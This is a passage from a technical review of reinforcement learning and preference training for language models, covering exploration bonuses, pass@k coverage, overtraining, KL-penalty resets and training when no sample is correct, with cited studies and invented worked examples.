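The cause is bad luck in sampling. Suppose the better response has a probability of 1 in 518, which is $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$ at $\beta = 0.02$. In 259 rounds the model draws 518 responses, and there is a 37% chance that none of them is the better one. Every pair then contains the same response twice, so the model learns nothing. The KL penalty isn't the obstacle, because with a reward advantage of 1, the optimum at $\beta = 0.02$ would give the better response almost all the probability. Lowering $\beta$ lets a rare response gain more probability once the model samples it, but doesn't help the model sample it.

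The bound describes a worst case, and it is weak at common settings. Pan and colleagues give the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.03 to 0.1. At 0.03 the bound is only 32 rounds, and at 0.1 the proposition doesn't apply. The average number of samples needed for a hard prompt, $1/p$, is a better guide to how long the search will take in practice.

### Exploration bonuses

Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, changes online DPO in two ways. It draws one response in each pair from the current model and the other from the reference, and it adds a term to the loss:

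$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\tilde{y}_i$ is the reference's response in round $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Minimizing this term makes the reference's usual responses less likely, which leaves more probability for others. In the two-response example, after a round that produces only the common response, the bonus pushes the model towards the rare one. It soon samples the rare response and learns that it is better.

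The number of rounds XPO needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum grows roughly as $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring factors for the range of rewards and the number of candidate models. The coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well a single distribution could cover the responses of every candidate model. It is at most 2 in the example, because a distribution can give each response a probability of one half, and no model can give either response more than twice that. The number of rounds no longer depends on how rare the better response is under the reference.

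The guarantee may be of little use for long responses. The only bound on $C_{\text{cov}}$ that always holds is the number of possible responses, which is huge even for short ones. $C_{\text{cov}}$ can be much smaller if the candidate models behave alike, but nobody knows its value for a real language model. The guarantee also requires finding the exact minimum of a loss that is hard to minimize. The bonus moves probability away from familiar responses without identifying which unfamiliar ones are good, and for a difficult proof nearly all of the unfamiliar ones are wrong. In a preliminary test, XPO matched other forms of online DPO with less preference data, which shows that it learns more efficiently but not that it discovers solutions that were out of reach.

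Some bonuses don't encourage exploration. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, analyze a design from two papers that appeared at about the same time as XPO. The bonus is larger when the reward model assigns high values to whatever the best KL-penalized model would produce. They prove that with the standard KL penalty, training with this bonus leads to the same set of models as training without it. With several other penalties, the bonus favors responses that the reference model already gives often. Their corrected bonus depends explicitly on the reference model's probabilities and encourages rarer responses more strongly. In their experiments, it produced more responses that the reference model rarely gives, and its best version outperformed the earlier methods, including XPO.

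### What comparisons leave out

Even unlimited pairs with perfect labels may not be enough for some goals, because a comparison shows which response is better but not by how much. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) illustrates this with three prompts that a model can't tell apart, so it must use the same strategy for all of them. The rewards below are invented but follow the pattern of the paper's example.

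| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, if it nearly always works | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| C, if it hardly ever works | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In both versions of C, the ranking is A, C, B on the first two prompts and B, C, A on the third. C is the best strategy in one case and the worst in the other, but no algorithm could distinguish the two cases because the comparisons are identical. Standard training on preferences behaves like a vote that gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so it picks A in both cases.

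Zhao and colleagues prove a general version. For any pre-trained model and any training algorithm, there are rewards for which the result is worse than the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of available strategies. They do not show that such rewards are common.

This problem doesn't arise for tasks with a simple right or wrong answer. If every response earns either 0 or 1 and the labels allow ties, each comparison gives the exact difference in reward, and these differences are enough to find the best strategy. The argument therefore doesn't apply to pairs labeled by a proof checker or an answer key, but it matters for goals with many degrees of success, such as a good research report or travel plan.

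Noisy labels can also supply the missing information. Under the Bradley–Terry model that DPO assumes, judges would prefer A to C on the first prompt 52% of the time if C nearly always works and 71% of the time if it hardly ever does, so enough repeated labels would reveal which is true. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify this pattern of noise in practice, and they prove that learning can still fail under a related pattern. A more dependable solution is to collect a few numerical scores as well. In theory, a number of scores proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies keeps the loss within a constant factor.

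They also looked for the effect in reasoning. A model that often stops to recheck its work resembles strategy C because it is slower on easy problems but may do better overall. For each of 50 questions, they took two correct responses, one that backtracked and one that didn't, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro judge which was better. It chose the direct response in a substantial majority of cases, so training on such preferences would discourage backtracking. Gemini stood in for human annotators, and the test didn't measure how often backtracking corrects a wrong answer. A verifier that checks only final answers would have accepted both responses, giving no preference between them.

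## Checking whether reinforcement learning widened or narrowed coverage

Reinforcement learning with a verifier usually raises pass@1. Since April 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether it also lets a model solve problems it previously couldn't, or makes some problems harder to solve. They can't settle the question by measuring pass@1, because it can rise while coverage falls.

### How to run the comparison

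1. Draw at least 256 samples per problem from the base model and from the trained model, with the same prompt, temperature, top-p, length limit and verifier.
2. Plot pass@k for both models, from $k = 1$ up to the number of samples.
3. Count the problems that only the trained model solved (gained) and those that only the base model solved (lost).
4. Draw a second batch from the base model and make the same count between its two batches. This shows how many gains and losses to expect from luck.

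In an invented benchmark, a model's success probability $p$ is 0.3 on half the problems and 0.01 on the other half. Training raises $p$ to 0.9 on the easier half and lowers it to 0.001 on the harder half.

| Samples | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| 16 | 57% | 51% |
| 256 | 96% | 61% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The curves cross before 16 samples. The trained model can still solve the harder half, but it needs ten times as many samples. A claim that training narrowed coverage is therefore incomplete without the number of samples.

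Counting gained and lost problems separately matters because pass@k shows only the net change. If training gains 10 problems and loses 30, pass@k shows only a net loss of 20. Chance can also produce apparent gains and losses. If each sample has a $p = 0.5\%$ chance of being correct, 256 samples all fail 28% of the time, so even if training changed nothing, about 20% of such problems would look gained and another 20% lost.

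*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) also sorts problems by the base model's success rate, $p$. The losses should be largest where $p$ is between about 0.2% and 10%, since repeated sampling can solve these problems but a training batch often contains no correct sample. The batch of samples used for sorting must be separate from the one used to measure losses, or problems that the base model solved by luck would look like losses.

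### The crossing curves of April 2025

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models on three kinds of task before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task | Models before reinforcement learning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
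| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Both models generated samples at a temperature of 0.6 from the same prompt, which contained no worked examples. In mathematics, each model generated 128 samples per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the small competition sets.

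The trained models led at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them, typically when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. On AIME 2024, one trained model led by nearly 30 points at $k = 1$ and still fell behind as $k$ grew.

Comparing the problems each model solved shows which ones were gained or lost after training. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, with four losses and no gains. A slice of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems had four losses and one gain. If gains and losses were equally likely, the nine changes across both benchmarks would split at least this unevenly about 4% of the time.

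Some correct answers in mathematics may be guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed easily guessed questions, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. The base model's successes on these problems therefore weren't all lucky guesses, though the AIME sample is very small.

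They also tested several possible causes:

- **Less varied output.** Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped only slightly.
- **Too few samples in training.** Drawing 32 samples per prompt instead of 8 raised pass@128 a little, but the base model still overtook.
- **No KL penalty.** Adding a small one left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

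Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contained all the reasoning of the trained model. Part of their evidence is that the base model gave the trained model's solutions high probability per token, but they checked this on only two problems. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500. Those results also suggest a less sweeping conclusion.

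| Training steps | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems | Pass@256, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered coverage by more than 4. In a comparison of six algorithms, where the GRPO scores come from the 150-step checkpoint, three finished with slightly higher pass@256 on the held-out problems than the base model. The differences amount to at most five problems, but they don't suggest that coverage must narrow from the start of training.

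### Disagreements about what counts as solved

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count a mathematics problem as solved only if a sample has both a correct answer and sound reasoning. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, is the ordinary pass@k estimator with $c$ counting only the samples that meet both conditions. CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning before the answer. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each sample's reasoning several times.

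They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. They reproduced the crossing curves on ordinary pass@k, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 samples. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data cutoff.

The two groups agree about the pass@k curves on AIME but disagree about how much of the base model's success comes from sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found sound reasoning for most of the hard problems that a 7B base model had solved, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Wen and colleagues inspected cases in which a model had some correct answers but no reasoning that the automatic judge approved, and they agreed with the judge's rejections. A larger hand-graded sample from both models would settle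 the disagreement better than another automatic judge.

A stricter standard doesn't always favor the trained model. On MATH500 and AMC 2023, the difference was small because the base model could solve most problems properly, and on Minerva, training brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with integer answers.

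They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose a sample contains sound reasoning with probability $q$. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and flawed reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$. The average reward is $q\alpha + (1-q)\beta$. GRPO subtracts this average and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards, so the average signal is

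$$\frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for sound reasoning,} \qquad -\frac{q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for flawed reasoning.}$$

With $q = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a third of the correct answers come from flawed reasoning, yet training still favors sound reasoning on average. The argument requires groups with both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't apply to problems that the model never solves. The training signal also runs out while some of the reasoning is still flawed. After 400 steps of DAPO training, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time, but the median share of those answers with sound reasoning was only about 70%.

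Results on programming problems conflict too, although correct programs are harder to dismiss as lucky guesses. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B had higher pass@k than the model it started from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, at up to 1,024 samples. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1, showed the same pattern on the newest version, where only medium and hard problems separated the models at large $k$. Yue and colleagues had found the usual crossing with DeepCoder-14B on LiveCodeBench, with the starting model ahead at large $k$. All three trained models started from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and both groups checked programs with unit tests, so the difference probably comes from the training recipe or the benchmark versions.

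The answer format also affects these comparisons. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept a response if any boxed expression in it matches the answer, instead of requiring the answer in one place. This raised the base model's scores on all their benchmarks. Under a stricter rule, a model could therefore appear to gain coverage just by learning where to write its answer. However, the lenient rule also gives a response with several boxes more chances to be marked correct.

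### Disagreements that come from the starting point

A single training run can both widen and narrow coverage. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure what share of those solutions the model found in 320 samples.

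| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The final model's pass@256 is 16 points above the base model's and 21 points below the step-50 checkpoint's. Fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs had a valid format, so much of the rise by step 50 may come from learning the format, but that can't explain the fall afterward.

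Zhou and Li traced the loss to the start of the solution. Late in training, the model almost never began with certain operations, such as "4 ×", even when they led to valid solutions. It completed a solution with a given first operation in 1.8% of attempts when it had to generate that operation itself, but in 21.2% when the prompt supplied it. It was also better at finishing these solutions than it had been at step 50. Mixing the step-50 weights back into the later layers raised the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering pass@1.

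*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that the effect of reinforcement learning on coverage depended on whether supervised fine-tuning came first. The researchers pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model, then applied reinforcement learning either directly to its checkpoints or after fine-tuning them on worked solutions. On GSM8K, direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, which the fine-tuning had already raised considerably.

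The researchers conclude that fine-tuning causes the narrowing. But for checkpoints with at least 10 billion tokens of pre-training, the two routes ended with about the same pass@32. The routes look different mainly because one comparison starts before the gain from supervised learning and the other starts after it. The experiment also stopped at 32 samples, too few to show many of the crossings that Yue and colleagues reported. The base checkpoints also had eight worked examples in the prompt, while the trained models had none.

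In their mathematics tests, Yue and colleagues mostly applied reinforcement learning to base models without fine-tuning them first, and coverage still narrowed. Prior fine-tuning therefore can't be the only cause. However, their base models were much further along in pre-training and could already solve most of the problems with enough samples, so reinforcement learning could add less coverage and remove more.

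Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published test of this kind in *Ring-Zero*. They trained a trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning directly after pre-training, with 16 samples per question. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept rising. After 3,600 steps, pass@1 was 89% on AIME 2024 and 83% on AIME 2025.

Tang and colleagues describe an early phase of discovery followed by a long phase of sharpening. The run is good evidence that coverage can rise above the base model's at this scale and that a long run doesn't have to erase the gain. It is weaker evidence that the model learned new reasoning, because the base model rarely wrote out step-by-step solutions and the early phase may have taught it to use knowledge it already had. Tang and colleagues call that knowledge a rigid upper bound. They plot pass@1024 without stating the values,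 and they don't report gained and lost problems separately.

### Too much training on problems the model already solves

Yuan, Chen and colleagues explain the late fall in coverage by how reinforcement learning spends its updates. For one problem, the derivative of pass@k with respect to $p$ is

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

When $k$ is large, a small increase in $p$, the probability that a single sample is correct, may barely improve pass@k. For example, one success in eight training samples for a problem suggests $p = 1/8$. Pass@256 would then be $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which differs from 1 by only about $10^{-15}$, so raising $p$ further would barely improve it.

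A problem with one success in eight samples has an expected pass@256 of 99.9% if all values of $p$ are equally likely beforehand, even though $p$ could be well below 1/8. If hard problems are much more common, with a density proportional to $p^{-0.65}$ (which corresponds to the exponent of 0.35 in the forecasting section), it is still about 99%. Almost all the possible gains in pass@256 are therefore on problems with no success in the batch.

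Yuan, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 MATH problems. By the end, 64% of the training was on problems that the model already answered correctly in at least seven of eight samples, up from 16%. The table gives averages over Minerva and OlympiadBench.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

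The last 15 epochs raised pass@1 by 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6. The run by Yue and colleagues shows a similar pattern with another model and dataset.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that a noticeable fraction of the problems the base model had failed in all 256 samples did become solvable, mostly early in training. A larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the average fell. Some of the gains must be luck, for the reason given above, but they are consistent with a second experiment. When training used only the problems with no correct sample in the batch, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes gave progressively worse results.

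In the experiment with unsolved problems, none of the model's samples were correct, so each update only made the sampled wrong answers less likely. This left more probability for other answers, including correct ones. Ordinary GRPO would skip groups of samples that are all wrong. A model can therefore gain coverage on a problem without first finding a correct answer to it. This doesn't show that the model learned a new method, since the correct answers may already have had a small probability before training.

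As Wen and colleagues recount, *ProRL* (2025) reported new reasoning patterns after prolonged reinforcement learning and suggested that earlier experiments had used too narrow a range of tasks and stopped before exploration could produce results. It also acknowledged losses in pass@k. These findings are compatible with the overtraining study, because more steps help coverage only if the model still has something to learn from them. Twenty passes over one set of mathematics problems repeat what the model can already do, while a longer run on new kinds of task keeps supplying problems it can't yet solve. The Ring-Zero run also moved on to harder problems during training.

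### How reward can rise while the best response disappears

Overtraining involves many problems that share one set of parameters. Huang and colleagues prove that what they call coverage collapse can happen even with a single prompt, no shared parameters and exact gradients, where neither interference between problems nor unlucky sampling can be the cause.

In their setting, each response has its own score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. REINFORCE changes the score of a response $y$ in proportion to

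$$\pi(y)\,(r(y) - J),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $J$ the average reward. A good response that is common therefore gains faster than a better one that is rare.

In an invented example, a prompt has a best response with reward 1 and a decent response with reward 0.8. The model initially gives the best response with probability 10% and the decent one with probability 50%. The remaining 40% is spread over a thousand poor responses with reward 0, so the average reward is 0.5. Per unit of learning rate, the decent response's score rises by $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$, three times as fast as the best response's, which rises by $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The table shows how training proceeds at a learning rate of 0.1.

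| Updates | Average reward | Probability of the best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10% |
| about 260 | 0.75 | 3.0% |
| about 2,000 | 0.795 | 0.48% |
| about 20,000 | 0.7995 | 0.09% |
| about 60,000 | just under 0.80 | 0.06% |

Training shifts probability to the decent response from the poor ones, which raises the reward, but also from the best one. Once the poor responses are almost gone, the reward can improve only by shifting probability from the decent response to the best one, which is now so rare that its score barely changes. The best response becomes the most likely one only after roughly another 100,000 updates. The reward therefore rises quickly and then plateaus, which looks like convergence.

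Huang and colleagues prove that training can make the best response exponentially harder to sample. For any small $\varepsilon$, they construct a case in which the base model needs at most six samples on average to produce the best response, but that number grows to roughly $e^{c/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$, for some constant $c$, before training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward. The number of updates needed grows with it. This is a worst case. With a single prompt and rewards of only 0 and 1, there is no decent response for training to get stuck on, although one way of solving a problem can still crowd out others, as in Countdown.

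### Why a fixed KL penalty fails and resetting the reference helps

How well a KL penalty towards the base model protects the best response depends on the penalty's strength, $\beta$. With a fixed reference, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. In the example, the best response would have a probability of only 35% at $\beta = 0.2$. Getting it to 99% requires $\beta$ to be about 0.03 or less.

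A penalty that weak does little to stop the collapse. Its pull on a response grows only with the logarithm of how far the response's probability has fallen, and REINFORCE multiplies that pull by the current probability. Once the response is rare, the product is too small to matter. Huang and colleagues prove that their lower bound holds for every strength of the penalty. This is consistent with the much lower pass@128 that Yue and colleagues saw with a small KL penalty, though they tested only one strength.

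The remedy is to keep the penalty strong and periodically replace the reference with the latest model. In the example with $\beta = 0.2$, each round that training solves exactly multiplies the odds of the best response over the decent one by $e^{0.2/0.2} = e$.

| Round | Probability of the best response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 7 | 99.5% |

Seven rounds with $\beta = 0.2$ have the same ideal end point as one round with $\beta = 0.2/7$, or about 0.029, but take a different path to it. In each of the seven rounds, the stronger penalty keeps the model close to a reference that still produces the best response reasonably often, so the round is easy to solve and gives the next one a better starting point.

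Huang and colleagues prove that, with such resets, variants of PPO (a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm) and GRPO can reach a near-optimal model using a number of samples and updates that depends on the base model's response coverage $C$. The proof is for a simplified model that learns on top of fixed features.

There is less practical evidence for resets. *ProRL* used them, and Ring-Zero's first stage replaced the reference every 400 steps, but neither result isolates their effect. Ring-Zero's penalty was also very weak, with a coefficient of 0.0001, whereas the theory relies on a strong one. In a smaller test on a 104-billion-parameter model, removing the penalty made training collapse, which supports using a penalty but isn't evidence for resetting its reference. Resets can also preserve damage. In Lin's experiments, described earlier, a KL penalty towards an already damaged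 model coincided with lower final accuracy. It is safer to reset only after checking that pass@k at a large $k$ hasn't fallen.

### Training for pass@k directly

If pass@1 is the wrong target for coverage, an obvious alternative is to make pass@k the reward. Its gradient for one problem is

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

You can estimate it by drawing $k$ samples and counting a correct sample only if all the others are wrong, because otherwise the group would have succeeded without that sample.

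For any one problem, the gradient of the new objective points in the same direction as the gradient of pass@1, so the new objective only changes how much weight each problem gets. The table compares the new objective with training on the same number of correct samples per problem, which raises the average of $\log p$.

| Success probability | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 | Average of $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
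| 0.001 | 1 | 7.9 | 198 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.8 | nearly 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | nearly 0 | 2 |

Training on pass@k with a large $k$ avoids updates on problems the model can already solve, but it also removes the reward for becoming reliable. A model that solves a problem with probability $p = 0.1$ fails nine times out of ten, yet its pass@256 is almost 1. The estimate is also zero whenever the batch contains no correct sample. Yuan, Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Yu (2025) that pass@k works better as a diagnostic of exploration than as a training objective.

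The paper's own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, keeps the ordinary update but changes the weight of each problem. It uses the number of correct samples out of eight to estimate how much the problem could still add to pass@k. With $k = 16$, the paper's setting, a problem gets a weight of 6.0 if no samples are correct, 2.1 if one is, 0.66 if two are and 0.19 if three are. The method skips problems with four or more correct samples. Unlike the plain pass@k objective, it still learns from groups in which every sample is wrong, by making those samples less likely.

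They compared it with a form of REINFORCE that gives correct samples less weight than incorrect ones, and with two simple changes to that baseline.

| Training method | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| Weighted REINFORCE, 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| Same, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
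| Same, without problems solved 6 or more times out of 8 | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

On these two benchmarks, the new method preserved the base model's coverage but didn't widen it. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. All results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

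Stopping early recovered much of the lost coverage without changing the training objective, and skipping problems that the model already solves did about as well. A good part of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported therefore came from the choice of algorithm and stopping point, and developers can avoid that part with simple changes to training. Gains well beyond the base model's coverage are rarer in these experiments, and the clearest ones come from models that began with poor coverage or had not yet learned the answer format.

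## What to do when no sample is correct

The training methods in the last three sections work only if the model produces a correct sample at least occasionally. On the hardest problems, it may never produce one within the sampling budget. There are several remedies, and the best one depends on why the samples fail.

### Why training stalls

Without a correct sample, rejection sampling fine-tuning and preference training lack the data they need, as earlier sections explained. GRPO stalls for a different reason. It weights each sample's update by an advantage,

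$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the sample's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. If one sample in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each wrong sample is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

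Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) note in *The Model Knows Another Way* that some training systems drop groups with no correct sample and draw other prompts instead. This keeps the batches informative but leaves out the hardest problems. Waiting for a correct sample may not help either. Twenty passes over the training set, with eight samples per problem in each pass, give 160 samples per problem. If the success probability $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success is only 1.6%.

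A model can still learn from a group of samples that are all wrong if the training algorithm makes wrong samples less likely, as in the overtraining study described earlier. But for a long proof or program, most of the probability taken from those samples will likely go to other wrong answers.

### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculated how many times a training algorithm has to query the verifier. In their setting, a response has $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$, each prompt has exactly one correct response, and only the model's final layer learns. If the base model gives the correct response with probability $\alpha$, a variant of REINFORCE can raise that probability to $1-\varepsilon$ with about

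$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

queries, ignoring logarithms. The margin $\gamma$ measures how clearly the model's features separate the correct next token from the others.

The number of queries is manageable if $\alpha$ isn't tiny, but for a model that guesses at random, $\alpha = k^{-N}$. Suppose the base model does no better than random guessing on 10% of prompts. Lowering the average error to 10% then takes fairly few queries, but in the worst case, going below 10% takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with response length. This is the base model barrier, and no algorithm that receives only final rewards can avoid it in the worst case. Better pre-training doesn't remove it either. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that if there are too few labeled examples to reach a given error by supervised training, the base model can be no better than random guessing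 on the prompts that matter.

Process rewards, which check the response after every token, avoid the need for exponentially many attempts. Similarly, opening a combination lock with $N$ wheels of $k$ positions each can take $k^N$ attempts, but $Nk$ are enough if each wheel clicks at the right position. For $N = 128$ and $k = 32$, the clicks reduce the maximum from about $5 \times 10^{192}$ attempts to 4,096.

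In a simulation of that size, the base model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$ on 4 of 32 types of prompt. Training with final rewards drew about 4 million samples, but the probability of the correct response stayed near zero on all four types. Training with process rewards raised the average probability across those four.

The barrier may be much lower in practice, because real problems usually have many correct responses and training on one problem can help with others. But the process rewards in the theory flag every wrong token immediately, which most real ones don't. A proof checker, for example, can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads towards a proof.

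### Finding out why every sample fails

1. Check the sampling budget. Draw samples from the actual training prompts at the training settings, and count successes over the whole set. Even a handful may be enough for reinforcement learning to start. Also check how many responses hit the length limit.
2. Check the prompt, the answer format and the verifier. Read some failed responses, and make sure the verifier accepts a solution that is known to be correct.
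3. Test each skill separately. Give the model the intermediate result it needs and ask for a single operation.
4. Test the combination. If the model performs each of four steps correctly 95% of the time, it should complete all four about 81% of the time. If it almost never does, the difficulty lies in choosing or connecting the steps.

The second check can prevent a lot of wasted training. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ways common mathematics graders can reject correct answers. For example, a grader that reads only the first boxed number rejects a response that boxes 20 and then corrects it to 25. Another rejects a correct answer unless it comes after the word "Answer:".

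For the fourth check, Qu proposes a handoff test, which puts the first $t$ steps of a verified solution in the prompt and measures how often the model completes the rest correctly. The table shows two invented models on a six-step problem. Model A gets each step right half the time. Model B gets the third step right only 1.6% of the time and the other five every time.

| Steps supplied | Model A completes | Model B completes |
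|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% |

The two models have the same unaided success rate, but A needs practice on every step and B needs help with only one. Naming the third step's operation in the prompt, without performing it, tests whether B fails to choose that step or fails to carry it out. The Countdown experiment in the previous section included a similar test, which supplied the first operation.

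### An experiment with two string operations

Qu's experiment from the first section used two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end. Operation G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 27415 gives 74152 and then 04152. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. A program checked every intermediate string and the answer.

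Qu fine-tuned three small models on F alone or on both operations, then trained some copies on 100 or 300 worked examples of combining the operations. All copies then received the same reinforcement learning with GRPO. The table gives pass@1 before and after GRPO, estimated from 64 samples on each of 150 held-out problems. The figures after GRPO are averages over three runs.

| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
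|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

After learning operations F and G separately, Qwen3-1.7B performed each almost perfectly but never combined them, and reinforcement learning left its accuracy on the combination at zero. When it was first trained on 100 worked examples of the combination, its accuracy started at 6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 45%. Its pass@64 also rose, from 18% to 48%, so reinforcement learning widened its coverage once it had some successes to learn from. Learning both operations first still mattered, because the same 100 examples did not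 help copies of the model that had learned only F.

Gemma is the exception. With F and G but no worked combinations, it still rose from zero to 48%. As the first section noted, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 samples each, which probably explains the rise. If it solved each of the six exactly once, its success rate was 6 in 128,000, or about 0.005%. At that rate, the 9,600 samples on held-out problems would contain no success 64% of the time, so a score of zero there was weak evidence that training would stall. A few successes were probably enough because all the problems use the same two operations, so learning from one helps with the rest. Qu gives this count only for Gemma, so the explanation is plausible but not fully tested.

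The experiment also shows that a model can fail a test of a single skill and still use that skill in a longer solution. The copies that learned F and then 300 combinations scored 0% or 1% when asked to perform G alone, but after reinforcement learning they solved 17% to 40% of problems that all required G.

### When reinforcement learning can teach combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported earlier, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string functions with meaningless names. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in a row, such as func_2(func_16(x)), without showing it the definitions. The test problems used functions that hadn't appeared in this second stage.

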